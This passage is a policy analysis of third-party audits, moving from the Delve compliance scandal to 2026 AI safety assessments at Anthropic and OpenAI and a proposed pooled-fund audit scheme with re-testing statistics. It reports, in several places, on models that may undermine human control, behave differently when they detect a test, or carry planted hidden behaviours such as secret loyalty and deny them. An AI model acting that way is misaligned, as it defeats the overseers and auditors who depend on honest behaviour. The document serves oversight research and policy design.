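A certificate is worth even less if nobody did the checks. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing these audits, of faking them by fabricating evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions and sending clients to audit firms that approved whatever they received (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The accusations cover both SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

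Delve disputes the claims and says its clients' reports look alike because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could well explain identical descriptions of common controls, but critics say leaked drafts also contained an auditor's conclusion written before the auditor had seen any evidence, which templates would not explain. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, the leak included 494 SOC 2 reports, and Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it. Captain Compliance also sells compliance products, so it may benefit from Delve's troubles.

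Even if the accusations turn out to be exaggerated, the arrangement they describe discourages thorough auditing. The client wants a report quickly to close a sale, and the software company competes on speed and price. If that company also steers clients to particular auditors, an auditor who asks awkward questions risks losing all of that business, not just one client. Captain Compliance puts the price of Delve's packages at $6,000 to $15,000, far below what established auditors charge, and low fees were also a warning sign in Gujarat.

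Reading the audit firm's files might not expose fabricated evidence, so a supervisor should also check a few controls against the client's own systems. For example, if a report says that a company removes former employees' access within a day, the supervisor could pick ten people who left and look up when their accounts closed. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable, so large customers could ask for the same records before they sign a contract.

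## AI company audits in 2026

Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company chose its assessors and agreed the terms with them, and the published terms include no penalty for a bad report. The table compares these two arrangements with the White House accord, the EU's code of practice and the most detailed proposal for AI audits. "Not set" means the arrangement leaves the matter open.

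| | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots | EU code of practice | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The company | The company | The company, which also approves individual staff | The company | Not set, but standard terms would limit auditor shopping |
| Who pays? | The company hires the auditor | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies computing | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing | Not set | Not set; alternatives to payment by the company need study |
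| What standard? | Each company's internal controls | Anthropic's risk reports and safety policy | Questions agreed with each assessor | The code and the company's own safety framework | Company claims, its policies, regulations and best practice |
| What access? | Not set | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff | Enough to evaluate the model | Deep access, rising with the level of assurance |
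| When? | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | Continuing | Six weeks (Transluce) or four months (Apollo) | Mainly before release | Regular audits, plus reviews after major changes |
| What is public? | Not set | METR's reports, after redaction | Reports, after redaction | Summaries, where needed | A standard report, redacted if necessary |
| What follows a failure? | A board committee should see that the company fixes it | Not set | Not set; Transluce's full findings go to a board committee | The European Commission can investigate and fine | Possible loss of insurance or public contracts |
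| Who checks the auditor? | Not set | Not set | Not set | The Commission can run its own tests | An "auditor of auditors" |

The OpenAI column relies mainly on terms that two of its four assessors have published, and the others' terms may differ.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

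1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

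The accord set no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post, they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that January date to review compliance.

The order of these dates is awkward, because a company should hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to point out gaps in the draft standards, but if it helps write them, it will later judge its own work. The standards are also internal, so each company can decide how demanding to make them. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually solve this problem.

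A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a lenient auditor and showing it very little. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

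This resembles Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Its members also set their own targets, and there was no detectable reduction in pollution even after outside certification became compulsory. The accord's one advantage over that programme is that an independent board committee can put pressure on a chief executive. The accord also mentions that laws may follow, which could work as a threat, but the companies may not take it seriously because Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

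### METR at Anthropic

The deepest access so far belongs to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). They can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

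METR published its first major report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, since faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for about 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. That is roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with 40 for a peer review of a single American nuclear plant (20 people for two weeks). Most of the work took place before the October announcement, so the report is only a partial test of the new arrangement.

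METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

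Deeper access may make such redactions more common, because an assessor that sees a company's training plans can learn more than one that sees only its models, but can publish less of what it learns. METR had carried out a shorter exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

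Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unpublished evidence for acceleration is stronger than the published evidence, and suggests that Congress demand the full report. That inference is plausible, but METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several reasonable interpretations.

### A disagreement about a factor of two

METR's access let the public learn something that Anthropic's public risk report had left out. In that report, published in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a confidential version was just under 2, and that the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied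 a factor of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the warning threshold.

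An earlier disagreement arose in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and broad questions.

Anthropic gave METR more access after the May review, which is weak evidence that an assessor can criticize a company without losing its role. Outsiders can't tell whether METR softened other findings. The reviews also don't show that Anthropic became safer. A company that disagrees with METR can keep its own conclusion, and the published terms don't require it to change anything.

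### How independent is METR?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report apart from free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is much less likely than Gujarat's old auditors to need a client's fee. But it does need access to AI companies, and only a few develop frontier models. Losing access to one could damage a specialist assessor's research and reputation even if it lost no income.

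*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to remove. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away.

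The criticism about removal is the hardest to answer, because the problem would remain even if METR's staff were completely honest. The social ties are concerning, but they don't prove bias. Familiarity seemed to make factory auditors slightly more lenient, and people who share an office or a social circle may be harder to criticise than a factory manager. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest it has kept at least some independence so far.

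Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. An evaluator could still have a conflict of interest if it wants to sell the company something else, so readers also need to know about any other business between them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme that followed is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

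| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help researchers find and fix problems |

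Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a few models and read their "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

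OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise inside a company long before it releases a model. The complete findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is best placed to act on them, but the public will not know whether the committee received bad news and ignored it.

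Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a more unusual condition, under which Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

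This condition protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also weakens one of an auditor's best methods for finding decoupling, which is to ask ordinary staff what really happens, as Boiral did at the certified Canadian factories.

Staff may also find it hard to speak freely to assessors. OpenAI has approved a list of employees who can talk to Apollo, and if any other employee gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticises this rule in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

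Companies may be limiting access in good faith, since they have good reason to fear that outsiders will lose their secrets. METR has reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models. But a company can also use security as an excuse to keep an auditor away from embarrassing evidence. Transluce's list of refused requests should help readers judge whether a company is doing so.

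Goodfire's role looks more like consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz says the arrangement resembles contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work may make models safer, perhaps more than an audit would, but a company should not count it as an independent check.

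*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible if early publication would help criminals exploit a flaw. A delay would be harder to justify if assessors found that the company had misjudged its own risks, because nobody could misuse that information in the same way.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

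The EU's AI Act has more legal force than any of the American arrangements in the table. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them and reduce serious risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, and it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not require every developer to hire an outside auditor, but companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip the outside test if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early enough and could not find a suitable evaluator.

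Both exceptions are reasonable for a small change to an old model or in a field with few experts. But they give the company some discretion over whether it needs an assessor. Employers in New York City used similar discretion to avoid bias audits of hiring software. The Commission can question a company's decision, which makes the exceptions harder to abuse.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

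The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which would allow something like the Gujarat back-checks. This power will deter poor testing only if the Commission uses it and has enough skilled staff.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a company could comply by disclosing that it used none.

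SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An assessor's report could help the state's attorney general prove a violation. But the law's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one penalty is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with an agreement to amend it to resemble California's law and bring it into force in January 2027. Both laws rely mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents rather than compulsory audits.

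California's SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, also proposed yearly audits of large developers.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, stalled in committee in 2025. It would have let the state approve private "independent verification organisations" to certify AI developers, and it would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. These organisations can adapt their standards faster than a legislature can. But a developer would have a strong reason to choose the most lenient one, since any certificate would bring the same legal protection. The state would have to withdraw approval from lenient certifiers for the scheme to work.

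### The fullest proposal

Brundage and colleagues describe a much more demanding system. Auditors would examine a whole company, including its unreleased models, its computer security and how its managers make safety decisions. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers should place in it. The level doesn't measure the company's safety, so a dangerous company could undergo a high-level audit and fail it.

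| Level | What it means | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on what the company provides | A starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller examination of the company | Not yet feasible |
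| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By these descriptions, Transluce's pilot seems closest to AAL-1. METR's access at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, but METR's November report covered one risk, not the whole company. Neither could rule out the kind of deception that Volkswagen used in emissions tests.

The proposal also includes an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers and endorsements for specialities such as security. Auditors could work together if no one auditor had all the necessary skills. Besides the "auditor of auditors" described earlier, independent researchers would publish assessments of how good the audits were.

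Drawing on other industries, Brundage and colleagues argue that confidentiality is not a good reason to refuse an audit, because companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories. On the same basis, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They also recommend standard contracts to make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor.

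The proposal's main recommendations do not specify who should choose or pay auditors, the feature that mattered most in Gujarat. It does call for urgent research into making auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them. Accreditation alone is unlikely to be enough, because Gujarat's auditors had to be certified too. The threat of losing accreditation will also be weak while only a handful of organisations can do the work.

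Some contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably benefit from more demand for audits. This is a reason to want views from people who would not be doing the auditing. It doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the proposal includes rules that would restrict those organisations.

### Should governments do the testing?

One argument for government testing is that a law can require a company to hand over documents, admit inspectors and stop using a dangerous model, whereas a private assessor has only the powers in its contract. Governments also know classified details about weapons that a private assessor may not be allowed to see, and government inspectors don't depend on keeping a company as a client.

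The evidence from American hospitals is mixed. State inspectors found serious faults that private accreditors had missed, but death rates were similar under both.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do everything themselves. Government testers can also face political pressure. The president's growing control over the board that supervises American financial auditors shows how this could happen. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race may also not welcome a report that would slow them down.

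A regulator can rely mostly on tests by companies and their evaluators and still keep the power to run its own, as the EU does. The White House accord has no such backup, and nobody has a duty under it to check whether auditors do poor work.

### Are audits premature?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure the danger. A model may do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. An accountant can check whether a warehouse holds the stock on the books, but there is no comparable procedure for checking that a model will never try to escape human control.

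Cotra still wants third parties to investigate important questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and independent researchers could judge whether an assessor had been careful or too friendly to the company. The November report on Anthropic falls short of that standard because it lacks the most informative evidence.

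Apollo Research is more optimistic about checking specific claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. One of the claims Apollo will test at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine human control during internal use.

Even a claim that clear is hard to confirm. Suppose an assessor reads 10,000 randomly chosen records of a model's work and finds no such attempt. If the model made an attempt in 3 of every 10,000 cases, which is 3,000 attempts in 10 million cases, the assessor would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the assessor would recognise every attempt, including those the model tried to hide. A single confirmed attempt, however, would disprove the claim.

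Cotra's objection is therefore strongest against audits that promise to certify a model as safe, and weaker against audits that look for false claims. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research was specific enough for METR to challenge, though METR could not determine the exact figure. The auditors of the EU's large platforms had only vague duties to check, so they mostly confirmed that the right documents existed.

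## Designing an AI audit regime whose effect could be measured

The Gujarat reform covered 233 plants, while the White House accord covers six companies. AI companies also differ from factories and hospitals in ways that make an audit more likely to miss a danger. Other differences make it harder to tell whether an audit missed anything, and these call for better measurement rather than a different kind of audit.

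### What makes AI audits harder to evaluate

Comparing three audited companies with three unaudited ones can't distinguish a good scheme from luck. Having so few companies doesn't make the audits worse, and it could help, because a supervisor has time to look closely at every one. But it also makes each client more valuable to its auditor.

Serious harm may also be too rare to use as an outcome measure. In the earlier example, a trial needed about 2,300 firm-years in each group, and six companies provide only six a year in total. An auditor can still check whether a safeguard works, even if it is rarely needed. The indirect effect is more worrying, because a careless auditor can keep a good reputation for years if nothing goes wrong. AI failures may no longer be rare, however. Cotra writes of a "recent wave of misalignment incidents" in 2026, in which AI systems acted against their developers'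 intentions. Counting such incidents would provide more data, but it would have the same drawbacks as counting near misses.

Secrecy mostly affects outsiders, such as readers of METR's redacted November report. Anthropic says that some of its information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. An outside assessor can also become a target for data theft. METR (2026) reports that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed.

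Secrecy makes an audit worse if the company can remove embarrassing findings, though a company with that power may not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. A scheme can also publish numbers without the evidence behind them. For example, reporting that auditors passed 47 of 50 claims, and that re-testers found two of the 47 false, would not help a competitor train a model.

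### What makes AI audits likelier to fail

The shortage of auditors threatens audit quality. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a British government count that suggests a much larger supply, with 524 firms selling AI assurance, 84 of them specialists. But it also cites a survey in which only 37 percent of self-described algorithmic auditing practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. Six companies don't need 524 firms, and Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably provide basic audits widely, but it could not yet give every developer the most demanding kind.

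Auditors also lack settled standards, so they may check whatever is easiest. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that over half of the documents it covered did not say who the auditor should be, and about two-thirds described ideas or proposals rather than actual audits. Testing specific claims, as Apollo Research proposes, avoids this problem, but Cotra points out that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Someone other than the company should therefore choose some of the claims to test.

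AI models can change so quickly that a correct audit is out of date within weeks, and experts have not agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Change also complicates re-testing, because a second team may examine a different model from the first. An AI company can avoid this by storing an exact copy of the model, its settings and its records for both teams to examine. In this respect, software is easier to re-test than a factory. In Gujarat, back-checkers typically arrived ten days after the auditor, by which time the smoke present during the audit had gone.

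Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes a false pass more likely and harder to discover. Auditors can avoid part of this problem by studying records of ordinary use.

### A design for six companies

Under a version of the Gujarat reform, the accord's signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan) would pay into a common fund run by an independent body. Brundage and colleagues guess that a moderately deep audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. Six such audits a year, plus re-tests and administration, might cost $9 million, or $1.5 million per company. That is 0.3 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest signatories.

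The fund would assign auditors at random. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues assigned plants to each audit firm in proportion to its number of certified teams, so that no firm got more work than it could do. The AI fund could do the same, after excluding auditors from the draw for any company where they have a conflict of interest. It should publish how many auditors were eligible for each company, because the assignment isn't random if only one was.

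Each auditor would receive a flat fee, set in advance based on the amount of work, regardless of the findings. The fee has to cover a proper audit, but good pay alone is not enough. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

The fund would therefore also pay a separate team to re-test some of the work. Gujarat used engineering colleges whose licences did not allow them to audit the plants in the study, so they had no business to win or lose there. For AI, a government institute could do the re-testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo Research were thought to have combined.

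Auditors would assess individual claims that they can find true or false. "We monitor our AI agents carefully" is too vague. "Our monitoring system recorded at least 95 percent of internal agent sessions in March" is better, provided the company also defines a session. Numbers alone don't make a claim precise. Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, according to Brinsa. To grade either version, an auditor would need an agreed way to measure the speed-up and an allowance for error.

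Each company would have 50 claims audited a year. It could propose 30 and the fund could choose the other 20, including some about models the company uses only internally. If a company refused access to the evidence for a claim, the auditor would record the claim as unverified, and the fund would publish the number of unverified claims. Without that rule, a company could improve its results by withholding evidence for its weakest claims.

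### What 60 re-tests can show

If six companies each make 50 claims a year, there are 300 claims in total. The re-testers pick ten at random from each company, which is 60 claims, or 20 percent. A false pass is a claim that the auditor accepted but the re-testers find to be untrue.

Suppose the true rate of false passes is 5 percent. Each re-tested claim then has a 95 percent chance of not being one, and the chance of finding none among 60 is:

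0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If the re-testers find no false passes in a sample of 60, we can rule out a false-pass rate above 5 percent with about 95 percent confidence. One false pass would raise that limit to 7.7 percent, and three would raise it to 12.4 percent. If auditors were as unreliable as Gujarat's before the reform, with false passes on 29 percent of readings, we would expect about 17 in the sample. The test is very good at exposing a corrupt or careless system, but it can't show that a system is nearly perfect. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 re-tests with no false passes, which is every claim in the year.

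The calculation assumes that the re-testers pick claims at random and that the claims are independent, but AI companies' claims will often be related. If one faulty logging system produced the evidence for ten claims, all ten could be false. Suppose claims came in groups of three that were always true or false together, and each re-tested group was checked in full. The 60 claims would then provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and a clean result would rule out only rates above 14 percent. The fund can limit this problem by choosing claims that rely on different systems and staff.

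The re-testers may also miss some false claims. If they caught only 80 percent of them, a clean result would rule out rates above about 6 percent instead of 5.

The result for the whole scheme also doesn't show that any one company's false-pass rate is low. If a company has ten re-tests in a year and no false passes, its rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Five such years would lower that limit to about 6 percent, if the company and its auditor stayed equally reliable throughout.

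Even a perfect score would reveal little about harm, because all 50 claims could be true while the greatest danger lay in something none of them covered. The 60 re-tests also give a minor claim about training records the same weight as a claim that nobody could steal the model. The fund could re-test every claim in a small, critical group and report those results separately. A low false-pass rate also wouldn't show that the scheme had improved accuracy, because the companies and their auditors might have been just as accurate without it.

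### Conflicts of interest when everyone knows everyone

Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as at risk when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies and charged them equal fees would get about 17 percent of its fees from each. To bring each share below 10 percent, it would need to earn more than 40 percent of its fees elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. A pooled fund makes the limit less important, because a company that dislikes a report can't withdraw its fee.

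But auditors can also depend on a company for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR was unusually open about how this affected its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of the four could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.

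These compromises may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. METR has also criticised a company it depended on, for example in its May review of Anthropic's risk report, but a scheme should not rely on an assessor's courage. The six companies could sign contracts that guarantee access for whichever auditor the lottery picks and require a public notice if a company leaves.

A lottery does less to address the social ties that Gyges criticises. Drawing lots among five similar organisations would not help if their staff all shared the same social circle. The fund could recruit some auditors from accounting and computer security firms, whose staff know less about AI but have fewer ties to the people who build it.

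Excluding everyone with a connection to an AI company could leave too few experts to do audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead auditor hold no shares in the audited company and that specialists on the team disclose theirs. Someone who recently left an AI company could answer a narrow technical question without leading the audit. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

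### Other ways to pay

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list who could pay for audits instead of the auditee: insurers, pools run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors, industry-wide levies, or a mixture of these. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat study, but they want progress on the question by the end of 2026.

They see insurers as natural employers for auditors, but with only six companies to insure, an insurer might be afraid of losing a customer. Insurers also couldn't pay for the worst catastrophes, so they would have little financial reason to distinguish a very large loss from an even larger one.

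If business customers paid for audits, no single customer would have much influence over the auditor, because there are many of them. But each would prefer the others to pay, and a hospital that buys an AI system cares more about errors in its own wards than about what a developer does with unreleased models.

A regulator's pool and a compulsory levy both prevent a careless company from saving money by staying out. Both need a law, or at least a contract that is expensive to leave. For six companies, a levy managed by an independent body seems the best choice, because it pays for tests of risks to the public as well as to customers and lets the fund assign auditors. Insurers and customers could still pay for extra tests that matter to them.

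### Measuring the effect

The accord provides a useful comparison because the companies have agreed to hire their own auditors by 31 December 2026. The fund could start re-testing claims at all six companies in January, while those auditors are still in place. Every six months, a lottery would choose two companies to switch to the pooled scheme, so all six would have switched after 18 months. No company would go without an audit while it waited. The study would compare the pooled scheme with auditors that companies choose themselves, which is the choice policymakers face.

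Over two years, this plan gives 60 re-tests before the switch and 60 after it. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the number needed in each group depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

| Fall in the false-pass rate | Re-tests needed before and after |
|---|---|
| From 29% to 6%, as in Gujarat | 39 |
| From 20% to 5% | 72 |
| From 10% to 5% | 431 |

The plan would therefore probably detect an improvement as large as Gujarat's, might detect a somewhat smaller one, and would usually miss a modest one. If the claims are related, all three numbers would be larger.

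The random order helps to separate the scheme's effect from general progress. There are 90 ways to divide six companies into a first, second and third pair. If the scheme had no effect, the lottery's order would show the largest improvement of the 90 only about 1 percent of the time. A company may start to improve before its turn, which would make the scheme look less effective than it is. Drawing each pair only a month before it switches would reduce this bias.

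Planted faults would test the auditors more directly. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. They scored an automated investigator on whether it could identify the behaviour. Its success varied greatly with the method used to train the model, so an auditor's score will depend partly on who hides the faults and how. Every auditor should therefore face a similar mix of planted faults, including both false records and altered models.

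Planting six faults per company a year would give the scheme 36, about the number needed to distinguish auditors who find 80 percent of them from auditors who find 50 percent. All the faults should be in isolated copies, where a missed fault can't hurt anyone. A few people at the fund would keep the list of faults and reveal it before the auditor published anything.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, so that nobody can change them afterwards. Companies and auditors should also register forecasts in advance, such as how many claims will prove false. A company that expected no false claims but had eight would learn that its controls were less reliable than it thought. When secrecy prevents an auditor from publishing its evidence, outsiders could still compare its forecasts with the re-test results.

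The remaining measure is how long a company takes to fix a confirmed fault. This is more closely tied to safety than the false-pass rate, because an accurate report improves safety only if it leads to changes. The re-testers should decide when a fault is fixed, because the company has a reason to call it fixed too soon.

### Predictions

In the weak design, each company chooses its auditor, nobody re-tests the work and a bad result has no fixed consequence. Researchers would still need to re-test some claims to judge the predictions, but the auditors would not know about the re-tests in advance. The strong design is the pooled scheme described above. The percentages are judgements based on the evidence from other industries.

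| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak design: auditors pass at least 90% of the claims they judge in the first two years | 75% | They pass fewer than 90% |
| Weak design: researchers find at least 6 false passes in 60 re-tests | 55% | They find 5 or fewer |
| Strong design: re-testers find at most 3 false passes in 60 | 60% | They find 4 or more |
| Strong design: auditors find a share of planted faults at least 15 points higher than auditors chosen by the companies do | 65% | The difference is below 15 points |
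| Strong design with no penalties: the typical time to fix a confirmed fault falls by less than a quarter | 60% | It falls by a quarter or more |
| Either design: no statistically detectable fall in serious harm within five years | 95% | An analysis registered in advance finds one |

The prediction about harm deserves the most confidence because it follows almost entirely from the small number of companies. It would hold even if the audits prevented a disaster.

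The high pass rate is also fairly likely, since auditors of the EU's large platforms gave positive opinions, with or without comments, on about nine in ten obligations. A high rate would not by itself indicate failure, because most of the claims could be true.

The prediction about false passes under the weak design is about as likely to be wrong as right. Auditors under Gujarat's old system charged less than an honest audit cost, whereas some AI assessors take no fee and have publicly criticised the developers they assess. If researchers found only one or two false passes in 60, the case for a pooled fund would be much weaker, and the money might be better spent on deeper access.

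The repair-time prediction is based on Gap's suppliers, which improved after a failed audit only where they faced a penalty. AI companies might respond differently, because their staff may want to fix a danger once they know about it. If repairs became much faster without penalties, better information would be enough to get at least some faults fixed, and a regulator could threaten only the companies that ignored their faults.
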